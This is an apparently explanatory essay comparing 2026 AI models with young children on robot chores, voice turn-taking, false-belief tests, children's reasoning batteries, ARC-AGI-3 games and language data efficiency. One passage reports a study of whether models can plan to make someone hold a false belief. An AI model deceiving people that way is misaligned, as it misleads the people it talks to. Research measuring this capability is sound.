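No robot has been shown to match a six-year-old on any of these tasks by Brooks's standard, which requires success with new objects in new rooms. Robots come closest on the simplest tasks, which are picking up ordinary solid objects and putting them where someone asks, opening and closing doors and drawers, and wiping surfaces. They now do these in unfamiliar kitchens, so Brooks's 2018 statement that no robot could do any such task in a new place is out of date. They are reliable enough to be useful if a person is on call to help.

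The model does well at folding clothes, peeling and slicing vegetables, and making a sandwich under set conditions, with the kinds of objects and equipment it has trained on. Robots can probably tie shoelaces under similar conditions too. In 2024, Google DeepMind showed a pair of robot arms tying one after training on demonstrations of that task, which is far short of being able to tie any child's shoe anywhere. The π0.7 tests did not cover chopsticks or handwriting. A robot arm can easily trace letters with a pen fixed in its gripper, but picking up an unfamiliar pen and adjusting the grip is a different skill.

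Robots are furthest from being able to do tasks that involve living bodies. A six-year-old can dress herself and pick up a cat without hurting it, which requires feeling how the cat shifts and giving way at the right moment. The closest task Brooks discusses is physical care for elderly people. In July he knew of no robot that could repeatedly help a person into bed, wash them or help them use the toilet, even if that was its only job.

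## Conversation and understanding other people

Brooks's two remaining goals are the conversation of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. By late 2026, voice models could hold a clear one-to-one conversation, but they still misread pauses, rarely adjusted their tone and often reacted to sounds that needed no reply. Since GPT-4, language models have answered the standard test questions about other people's beliefs about as well as six-year-olds, but people disagree about what those answers prove.

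None of the main voice tests of 2026 included children. The comparison with a four-year-old therefore rests on Brooks's description and on everyday experience.

### Taking turns

A conventional voice assistant uses one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read it aloud. It assumes the user has finished after a silence, often of about half a second. People also pause for that long in mid-sentence, so a short wait makes the assistant interrupt and a long one makes it slow to reply.

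*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on recordings of voice actors talking in pairs. An OpenAI detector that relied on silence alone identified 95.5% of the ends of turns, but it also wrongly signalled an end in 52.5% of the pauses within turns. Another OpenAI detector that took the words into account made that mistake in only 2% of the pauses, but identified just 30% of the ends.

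People do better because they predict the end of a turn from the words and the melody of speech. In the same recordings, leaving out interruptions, listeners typically started speaking 151 milliseconds before the other person finished. Google's Gemini 3.1 Live responded to 66% of turn endings, typically 1.2 seconds late, though that includes network delay. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Casillas and Frank in which even one- and two-year-olds could predict a change of speaker.

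Some newer models are "full-duplex", meaning they listen while they speak. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) played the same synthetic speech to three commercial full-duplex models in August and September 2026.

| Skill | GPT-Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits through a 1.5-second pause in a sentence | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Replies promptly once the user has finished | 97% | 93% | 96% |
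| Stays on track when the user says "mhm" | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Deals with an interruption | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| Whispers when asked | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Keeps facts straight over 22 to 24 turns | 85% | 67% | 88% |

Network delay inflates some of these scores. GPT-Live's server keeps its own clock, so He and colleagues could remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds. They found that the model had started to speak during 28 of the 30 pauses, but the delay had made most of this speech arrive after the pause ended. With the delay removed, the model's overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. Part of that fall is misleading, because the test also penalized the model for starting 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user finished, which is close to what people do. If those early starts counted as successes, the score would be about 71%. Talking during a pause is still a real fault, and GPT-Live sometimes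 used the pause to correct the user's grammar unasked.

Delay probably also explains why Gemini spoke in only 2% of the pauses in TurnBench. Natural pauses within a turn typically lasted half a second, so a reply triggered by one would usually have arrived too late to count.

Tone of voice is a clearer weakness. Brooks's four-year-olds whisper and shout, often appropriately. He and colleagues whispered requests to seven systems, such as one for a reminder while a baby was asleep, and only 2 of the 35 replies were quieter than usual. The models often understood the situation. GPT-Live's words suited the request in 9 of 10 cases, counting both whispered and shouted requests, but it never lowered its voice.

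### Noise, accents and remarks meant for someone else

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks. The models completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks over a clear line with American accents, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

No four-year-old could rebook a flight, so the drop in performance when speech gets harder to follow is more informative than the share of tasks completed. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing, but it could reason at length before each reply. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, completed 54%, barely more than the best voice model over a clear line. Much of the difference between voice and text therefore seems to come from voice models having little time to reason. Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's model on the retail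 tasks by 18 percentage points but Google's by only 1, so current methods can be made to handle varied accents.

The simulated callers also coughed, murmured "mm-hmm" and said things like "hold on" to someone else. OpenAI's model correctly ignored only 6% of these events, and the best of the three, xAI's, ignored 57%. Five months later, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reported 41% for OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 74% for Gemini 3.1 Live. The tests differ, so the rise is only a rough sign of progress.

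A model can also score well on ignoring distractions by doing very little. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic ignored at least 96% of the distractions in every setting Bhosale and colleagues tried, but completed only about 1% of its tasks. A four-year-old absorbed in a conversation ignores a cough and still answers the next question.

### Working out who is being spoken to

Brooks pointed out that four-year-olds in a group don't need to hear their name to know that a remark is for them. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 2,000 scripted scenes in which three or four people talk in the presence of an assistant called Aria. In one version of each scene, the speaker names Aria when asking for help, and in the other only the context shows whom the request is for.

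Gemini 3.1 Pro read the scenes as transcripts with every speaker labelled. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that did not. The model had the exact words, so mishearing does not explain the lower rate. It may have been too cautious about joining in or missed the cues.

The best of the eight speech models, the openly available MiniCPM-o 4.5, responded to about 94% of the requests addressed to it, whether or not they named Aria. It also stayed quiet after 96% of the requests addressed to other people or devices. But fewer than half of its answers were correct. Most of the other models did not reliably stay silent when they should have, and one, PersonaPlex, spoke in 96% of the stretches where it should have been silent. The voices were synthetic, and the speakers took turns more neatly than a family does in conversation.

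Fukuda and colleagues tested how well people and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the person or group being addressed in recordings of real four-person meetings. Twelve adults, all non-native speakers of English, were right 66.6% of the time, and Gemini was right 61.4% of the time. Always guessing "the whole group" would have been right 28.4% of the time. The adults were watching strangers on video, so people in the room would probably do better.

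Gemini's score barely changed when the researchers gave it only the transcript, without sound or pictures (59.6%). It rose to 64.1% when they told the model where the speaker was looking. The model was working mainly from the words and getting little from faces and voices, the cues Brooks stressed. Words alone were enough, however, for a text-only model to beat the adults at predicting who would speak next.

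### The false-belief task

Psychologists test whether a child understands beliefs by giving someone in a story a false belief. In the version Brooks describes, a child and another person see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches. The experimenter then asks the child where the elephant is and where the other person will look for it when they return.

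The correct answer to the second question is box A. A child who can't separate her own knowledge from someone else's will say box B, because that is where the elephant is. The other person's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if that person had stayed and watched, the child could answer correctly by reporting what she knew.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original false-belief test in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose chocolate is moved to another cupboard while he is away. The ability to understand that someone else holds a false belief develops between the ages of about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Passing the test is therefore an easier standard than Brooks's goal of matching the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who can also infer what people want from what they do and notice when someone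 lacks information and could use help.

### How language models have done

A language model takes the test as a short written story. It may have read the story before, since textbooks and papers have retold it for forty years. For a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski therefore had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write forty new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In another 2024 comparison, also described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and was better than them at understanding irony.

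Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 how fragile such successes could be. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had misled them.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its mistakes are poor evidence about current models. Later assessments are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many of these tests, but that simple changes to the tests can still make them fail. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes the answers more robust, which would favour the newest models, because most of them reason before answering. Ullman's stories can no longer settle whether current models have this ability, since the training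 data of a model trained after 2023 may include those stories too.

### Understanding or familiarity

Sceptics think a model can pass a false-belief test by following a template: someone leaves, an object is moved, and the answer is where the object was before. Changing the names and objects doesn't rule this out, because the plot stays the same. Ullman's result is what we would expect from a model following the template, since GPT-3.5 still gave the usual answer after he changed the story so that the person had no reason to hold the false belief.

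Pairs of stories would test this directly. In both, Maxi is outside when someone moves the chocolate, but in one he is watching through the window. A model would get credit only for answering both correctly, which it couldn't do by following a fixed template. The stories would have to be new, and the detail that changes the answer would have to vary, or developers could train a model on the pairs too.

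*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. When the researchers pushed the signals in the directions the classifiers had found, the models' answers changed, even on other belief tasks, a result that memorised answers would not explain well.

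In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the components that models use to solve the task, mostly in the mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Photographs don't have beliefs, but the same components respond to photographs that are out of date, such as one that shows the elephant in box A after it has moved. The components also respond in tasks that contain no natural language.

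This finding is evidence against memorisation, but also against the idea that the model relies only on a mechanism for understanding minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has such a mechanism as well. For premise 1, which mechanism the model uses matters less than what it lets the model do. Tracking out-of-date information is enough to predict where Maxi will look, but it would not be enough to work out why he wants the chocolate or whether he would be upset to find it gone.

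### Acting on what someone else believes

A model that can predict where Maxi will look might still fail to tell him that the chocolate has moved. The test question makes it clear that Maxi's belief matters, but in ordinary conversation nobody asks that question, so the model has to notice the belief, keep track of it and choose what to do.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to make someone else believe something, whether true or false. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the target belief was false as when it was true. If it succeeded 80% of the time with true beliefs, for example, it would succeed about 39% of the time with false ones. People also found false beliefs significantly harder to induce, so the drop alone isn't evidence of a weakness specific to AI. A model trained to be honest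 might also hold back from deceiving someone, which would look like inability.

One setting in DuplexWorld makes a similar demand without any deception. A voice model guides a pedestrian through a simulated city by phone. It has the map and the walker's approximate position but not the direction the walker is facing, so it has to work that out from the conversation for "turn left" to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Live got the walker to the destination in 98% of calls, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 40%. Gemini often took a roundabout route, and only 49% of its calls also met the efficiency standard.

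The walker was a computer simulation, and each model made only 45 of these calls, but the difference between the two models is large. In 2026, only one of two commercial models released at about the same time could keep track of another person's point of view during a live conversation.

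## Reasoning tests and working out unfamiliar rules

In March 2026 no AI system scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. By November the best systems matched the human baseline. In results from the first half of 2026 on reasoning tests that children also took, models were good at vocabulary and arithmetic but did no better than guessing when they had to work out how a shape would look after being rotated. Both kinds of test are relevant to premise 2, because research involves reasoning about new problems and finding out how unfamiliar things work.

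### Six tests for 1,547 children

LEVANTE is an international project that gives children the same computer-based tests in several languages. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada on six of these tests. Four of the tests cover vocabulary, sentences, mathematics, and other people's beliefs and feelings. In the fifth, matrix reasoning, the child sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing and picks the picture that completes the pattern. In the sixth, mental rotation, the child sees a shape and decides which of two others is a rotated copy of it and which is its mirror image.

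The sample is far larger than the twenty children per age who took the short version of BabyVision. Psychologists had also checked beforehand that the LEVANTE tests measure children's abilities consistently.

The software picked questions near each child's level, so children's raw scores are not comparable. Tan and colleagues instead gave each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimated both from the answers. In the basic version of their model, the chance of a correct answer is

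P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If her ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The full model also allows for lucky guesses. The researchers could use the estimates of ability and difficulty to work out how the children would have done on questions they never saw.

Larger models did better overall, and did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in one of the analyses correctly. But all 22 models were close to chance on mental rotation, and even the best commercial models were weak at matrix reasoning. Tan and colleagues tried many ways of wording the rotation questions for smaller models, but no wording reliably raised their scores above chance.

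The more capable models were also more similar to children in which tests they found hard, though two random halves of the children were even more similar to each other. Within a test, models and children were only weakly similar in which questions they found hard. Children had more trouble than models with fractions and multiplication, while the hardest mathematics questions for models involved counting things in a picture. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models.

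A model can get as many questions right as a child and still choose different wrong answers. To measure this, Tan and colleagues asked each model every question at least ten times and compared how often it chose each answer with how often children of similar ability did. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model's answers predict the children's less well. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the questions about beliefs, the smallest models were closest to the least able children, who were often the youngest, and larger models were closer to more able children. A weak model's mistakes can therefore look quite childlike. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

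The poor results on rotation are probably out of date for the best systems. The newest commercial models in the comparison were GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came before the steep rise in BabyVision scores that August. The researchers also shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels and limited answer length, which may have held back models that reason at length. Special-purpose vision networks can already solve mental rotation problems, so the skill is possible for neural networks.

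### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

Matrix reasoning and rotation, like the tangled lines of BabyVision, are hard to solve from a verbal description. Two other tests show the same pattern in older models.

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged three to five on visual analogies. Each child saw an object change, for example by turning red, doubling in size, flipping over or being joined by another object. The child said what sort of change it was, then exactly how the object had changed, and then picked the picture that showed a different object after the same change. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, was often right about the sort of change but did worse at describing it exactly and worse still at applying it to a new object. The children did fairly well at all three steps and beat o1 on changes of number and on reflections, although o1 was better at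 naming some kinds of change.

Words seem to help children with these puzzles too. When the researchers dropped the two verbal questions and asked another 20 children only for the final picture, those children did worse. Adults were just as accurate without the questions but took longer.

*KiVA* was good evidence for premise 1 when it came out. But the version of o1 it tested dates from December 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

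The contrast is sharper in KidGym, a set of 12 tasks on a small grid, with categories taken from the Wechsler intelligence scales for children. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave models two similar jigsaw tasks. In one, the model had to find the missing quarter of a picture of something with a name, such as a goldfish, and the best model got 83% right at the easiest level. In the other, it had to assemble an abstract pattern from four pieces, and the best score was 30%, where guessing would score 25%.

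Models were also weak at counting. They had to collect an exact number of items from piles of one to three, and the best score at the easiest level was 72%. They often mistook a small pile for a single object. Sharper images raised the score of o3, o1's successor, from 30% to 59%, so part of the difficulty was seeing the items.

Despite the title, no children took KidGym. Its human baseline comes from university students aged 20 to 25, who got nearly perfect scores on every task. Ye and colleagues therefore show how far the models of 2025 fell short of adults, but not how a six-year-old would have done.

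### Why a mental age misleads

A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same test score. The number is useful because children's abilities tend to rise together, so a child who reads like a nine-year-old probably also counts and draws roughly like one. News reports sometimes give AI models a mental age too, although models' abilities do not rise together in this way.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built a battery called ChildAgentEval, with ten tests in the style of the Wechsler scales that an AI agent takes in a web browser. They converted the results into scores relative to children of a given age, which can be put on the familiar IQ scale. On that scale 100 is the average for the age, and about two thirds of children fall between 85 and 115. These are the scores of an agent running on GPT-5.4:

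| Ability | Compared with 7-year-olds | Compared with 16-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Overall | 131 | 103 |

GPT-5.4's overall score matches that of an average 16-year-old, but none of the abilities in the table is at that level. Its verbal ability and memory are far higher, while its visual reasoning is below that of about 98% of seven-year-olds. Someone who relied on the mental age of 16 would trust it with a diagram that most seven-year-olds could read better, and might not think to use it for a difficult text.

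The individual scores also need careful interpretation. The published Wechsler scale stops at about 160, so a score of 180 means only that the agent scored above the scale's maximum. Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent can imitate a child of a given age, which would be useful in a tutor, so they told it which age to play. This instruction had little effect on GPT-5.4, which earned 53% of the marks when playing a seven-year-old and 52% when playing a 16-year-old. Its overall score therefore drops from 131 to 103 as it is compared with older children.

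The tests may not measure the same thing in a model as in a child. Remembering a string of digits is hard for a child, who has to hold it in her head, but a language model can usually reread the whole conversation. Ye and colleagues decided against timing their models because a model's speed depends largely on its size and hardware.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the researchers behind *KiVA*, argues that there is no single, all-purpose intelligence that a person or a machine has more or less of. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* describes the talk in which she makes this argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She calls AI an "alien intelligence" and wants to study it with the methods psychologists use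 on babies and animals, which also cannot be assumed to think like adults. As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the people questioning it.

All this leaves premise 1 intact but weakens premise 2. Under premise 2, programming, research and a child's everyday skills all draw on a single general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a system that is off the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

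### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

Gopnik bases her own case for a gap on a distinction between two ways of learning, not on test batteries. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2024), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik distinguished learning from other people from learning by acting on the world and seeing what happens. A child does the first when she learns the names of the planets, and the second when she drops things from her high chair. In their view, language models are very good at the first, and belong in the same category as writing, printing and libraries, which also let people use what others have already learned. They argued that the second requires a learner that seeks the truth about the world and revises its beliefs when an experiment goes wrong, and they doubted that training on text and pictures would produce one.

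In one test, children, adults and GPT-4 had to choose a tool for a task when the usual one was missing. For example, the task might be to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot works because its round base can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 96% and GPT-4 about 76%. When asked only which objects go together, GPT-4 did about as well as people, scoring 83% against 88% for the children and 85% for the adults.

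The pattern fits Gopnik's view, but the gap is small, and the models improved quickly. An OpenAI model from a few months before GPT-4 (2023) chose the useful object only about 9% of the time. The task also lets a model choose from a list, so it tests whether the model can recognise a good improvised tool, not whether it would think of one.

The other experiments use a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, known as blickets, are placed on it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets, and sometimes what kind of rule the box follows. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and two colleagues, some four- and five-year-olds and some undergraduates first saw blocks that did nothing on their own but set off the box as a pair. They then saw a new block, D, fail several times on its own but set off the box when paired with another block, F. If the box needs two blickets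 at once, D is probably one of them. The children were more likely than the undergraduates to conclude this. Most adults stuck to the more usual idea that a single block sets off the box, and said that only F was a blicket.

Kosoy, Gopnik and colleagues later put the box on a screen and let children try out combinations of blocks for themselves. The children found the rule after a handful of tries, while the learning algorithms of the time struggled even with much more practice. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), by Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues, reports that language models given the same problem reliably found rules in which one block is enough but often missed rules that need two, much as adults do.

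That result casts some doubt on premise 2. If undergraduates do worse on this task than four-year-olds, people can become scientists without a young child's open-mindedness about blickets, and a machine might do research without it too.

Gopnik has kept to her position as models have improved. In a 2022 *Presidential Column* for the Association for Psychological Science, she contrasted "the creative 4-year-old and the predictable AI". She restated the view in July 2026 in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik 2026), using three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told an audience that the Jewish legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, is "not the story that actually captures what the current systems are doing". She prefers the folk tale in which strangers promise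 to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add a carrot here and an onion there. In this comparison, the algorithm is the stone, and the flavour comes from everyone who wrote the text, rated the answers and learned how to word the questions.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to Gopnik's second kind of learning. It is the third in a series of tests run by ARC Prize, a non-profit. The first two use static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3 the solver plays a game with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to a copy of the launch announcement on Elektrine, and has to apply what they learn on one level to harder ones.

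According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to try things out to get information, build a model of the game that predicts what will happen next, decide what counts as winning, and plan a route there while correcting mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games isolate abstract reasoning, since they leave out language and most knowledge of the world. The score also depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that stumbles on the solution after hundreds of wasted moves earns very little.

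*Generative AI Pulse* collected the first results, in which the human baseline was 100% and the best model scored 0.37%. Model scores then rose faster than on any other test in this comparison.

| Date (2026) | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
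| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

The November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*. For July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it was also the first model researchers had seen express a game as algebra, writing its own equations for how things reflected.

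Between July and November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores depending on the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, and with it Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000. A second harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets long. With that one, Astra scored 99.9% and the run cost $19,000. A child who tries a lever remembers a minute later what it did, without deciding to make a note of it. The second harness gives the model something similar, so the higher score is the fairer one to use for premise 1. The near-perfect scores in November may depend on the same kind of help.

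Smaller models have not kept up on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two sets of still puzzles in November but 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. Inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is evidently a different skill from choosing what to try, as Gopnik would have predicted. It did not follow from her view that the largest models would acquire the second skill within eight months.

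Some of the rise may come from practice. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, developers can build thousands more like them, and training on enough of these will teach a model what sort of rule to look for. The scored games are not public, so a model cannot have memorised them. It is much less certain how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar things other than small games on a grid. The human baseline does not come from children, but the best models explore the ARC-AGI-3 games as efficiently as capable people do, and six-year-olds are unlikely to do better.

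### Whether new mathematics answers Gopnik

AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026. People who think the gap is closing often cite this in reply to Gopnik, arguing that models should not be able to prove new results if they only pass on what people have already found.

The reply succeeds against that claim, because the proofs did not exist yet and nobody could have written them into the training data. The methods did come from human mathematicians, as a defender of the stone soup story can point out. But human mathematicians also get most of their methods from other people, so if borrowing methods ruled out discovery, hardly anyone would ever have discovered anything.

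Skill at mathematical proofs is weaker evidence against the claim about learning from the world. A mathematician needs no new facts about how objects behave, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. But a learner can find out which blocks set off the blicket box only by putting blocks on it. A system could be excellent at proofs and still be bad at choosing which block to try first.

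ARC-AGI-3 is therefore the stronger reply, because its rules are also hidden until the player acts. Like the blicket box, its games are tiny, respond instantly and carry no penalty for a wrong move. Gopnik's defenders could object to the games on these grounds, but anyone who accepts the box as evidence that children can discover how things work has to give the games similar weight as evidence about models.

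The games don't test how children explore when nobody has set them a task. A toddler decides for herself to investigate a cupboard, in a room where things break, roll away and behave differently on different days. She also keeps what she learns, while a model usually loses its discoveries once the game is over. The physical part of the gap still seems wide, given the robots that fail one time in three at unfamiliar chores.

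Premise 2 also requires AI research to depend on the abilities that AI still lacks. But much of that research takes place on computers, where experiments run as coded and results are numbers. In those respects it is closer to ARC-AGI-3 than to a toddler's cupboard, though it is still hard to check whether a researcher has chosen the right thing to study.

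## How much data children and AI models need to learn

By the age of five, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 500 billion tokens (words, punctuation marks and pieces of words), and developers now routinely train models on trillions. In the amount of language it learns from, AI has moved further away from children, even while its scores on vision tests and games were catching up.

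Data efficiency matters to the argument for calm mainly because it may affect how soon models acquire the abilities they still lack.

### Counting the words

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, estimates that children hear at most about 1 million words a month. Children in homes with little talk hear about 100,000. The range is therefore about 1.2 million to 12 million words a year.

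GPT-3 was therefore trained on roughly 8,000 to 80,000 times as much language as a five-year-old has taken in. The ratio is smaller for heavy readers. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words, and GPT-3 was trained on about 1,250 times that. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, these ratios are 20 times higher.

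The low estimate for children is more informative than the high one, because children who hear only 100,000 words a month still learn to talk and can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. Six million words by the age of five must therefore be enough, given everything else a child has to work with.

### Where 92,000 years comes from

A person who learned language at the same rate as ChatGPT would need 92,000 years, according to *Brains over Bots* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. Newspapers and universities repeated the claim widely, but the release doesn't show the calculation, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it used to train ChatGPT.

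The obvious method is to divide the size of the training set by the number of words a person hears in a year. With GPT-3's 500 billion tokens, the answer is 92,000 years if the person hears about 5.4 million words a year, or 15,000 a day. A trillion tokens and 10.9 million words a year give the same answer. Both rates fall within Frank's range, so the institute probably did something like this. Other reasonable inputs give very different answers:

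| Training set | At 1.2 million words a year | At 12 million words a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens (GPT-3) | 417,000 years | 42,000 years |
| 1 trillion (Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022) | 833,000 years | 83,000 years |
| 3.6 trillion (an unnamed company's model, from a leak) | 3 million years | 300,000 years |
| 10 trillion (illustration) | 8.3 million years | 833,000 years |

The table counts each token as a word. In ordinary English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so converting tokens to words would lower every entry by about a quarter.

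A bigger problem is the assumption that a model needs its whole training set to learn language. Much of that text covers chemistry, law, programming and other subjects that no toddler knows. The 92,000 years is how long a person would need to hear everything the model has read. If 100 million words were enough for a model to learn English grammar, for instance, the same calculation would give 8 to 83 years.

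### Why children learn so efficiently

The press release publicised a theory by Caroline Rowland, a psychologist at the institute, and five colleagues in Britain. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that children actively build their knowledge of language, and describes four components of the process. Slides by a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo give examples of each component (神藤, 2025, *Constructing language*).

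Children generalise from what they hear and use what they have already learned to learn more. They first work out the speech sounds of their language, then match stretches of speech to what they see, and later use a word's position in sentences to work out what kind of word it is.

Children also use several senses at once. With rich enough input, 16-month-olds can find the boundaries between words and sort the words into categories such as nouns and verbs at the same time. Researchers used to think that a child had to find the boundaries first.

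The third component is activity. Babies handle unfamiliar objects to find out where one ends and another begins, and they explore more when a situation is ambiguous. They also babble, and how early and often they babble partly predicts their later language.

Finally, children change as they learn. A child needs some understanding of other people's minds before she can learn sentences that begin "I think that". Japanese babies can hear the difference between "l" and "r" at first but gradually stop noticing it, which makes Japanese easier to learn.

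Rowland and her colleagues offer this as a framework for future theories, so they do not say how much each component contributes. Frank has since measured something close to the first component.

Some of the press coverage in August 2026 also drew on Frank's work. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reported on an interview Frank gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Frank said that toddlers begin to produce clear sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million.

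Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, reports a similar experiment. He first analysed checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, had repeatedly marked the words their child said. The children were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it, and the odds that a child of age t says a given word are

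P / (1 − P) = c · t^κ,

where c depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, each hearing counts the same at every age. If κ is larger, later hearings count for more.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months, her chance at 22 months would be 52% with κ at 1 and 74% with κ at 11. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, but a few years later she can use "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo.

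Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For the models, κ was around 1. They followed the usual scaling law for language models,

L = E + B / D^β.

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, D is the amount of data, E is the part of the error that no learner could remove, and B and β are constants. Each doubling of the data removes the same share of the avoidable error, L − E. If β is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, that share is 19%, and halving the avoidable error takes ten times as much data. For children, the share removed by each doubling grew as they got older.

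Frank suggests two reasons: children's memory and processing speed improve, and the language they already know helps them guess what new words mean. He doubts that the order of the input explains much, because parents do not usually tailor their speech closely to a child's level, and models have not benefited from getting simpler text first.

The comparison is imperfect because children and GPT-2 were measured differently. Parents reported the words their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking. For GPT-2, Frank measured how predictable each word became. Still, a κ above 10 is so far from 1 that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

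### Training models on a child's share

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model they can on 10 million words or, in another track, 100 million. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains, a model may go through its text ten times, and there is no limit on computing power.

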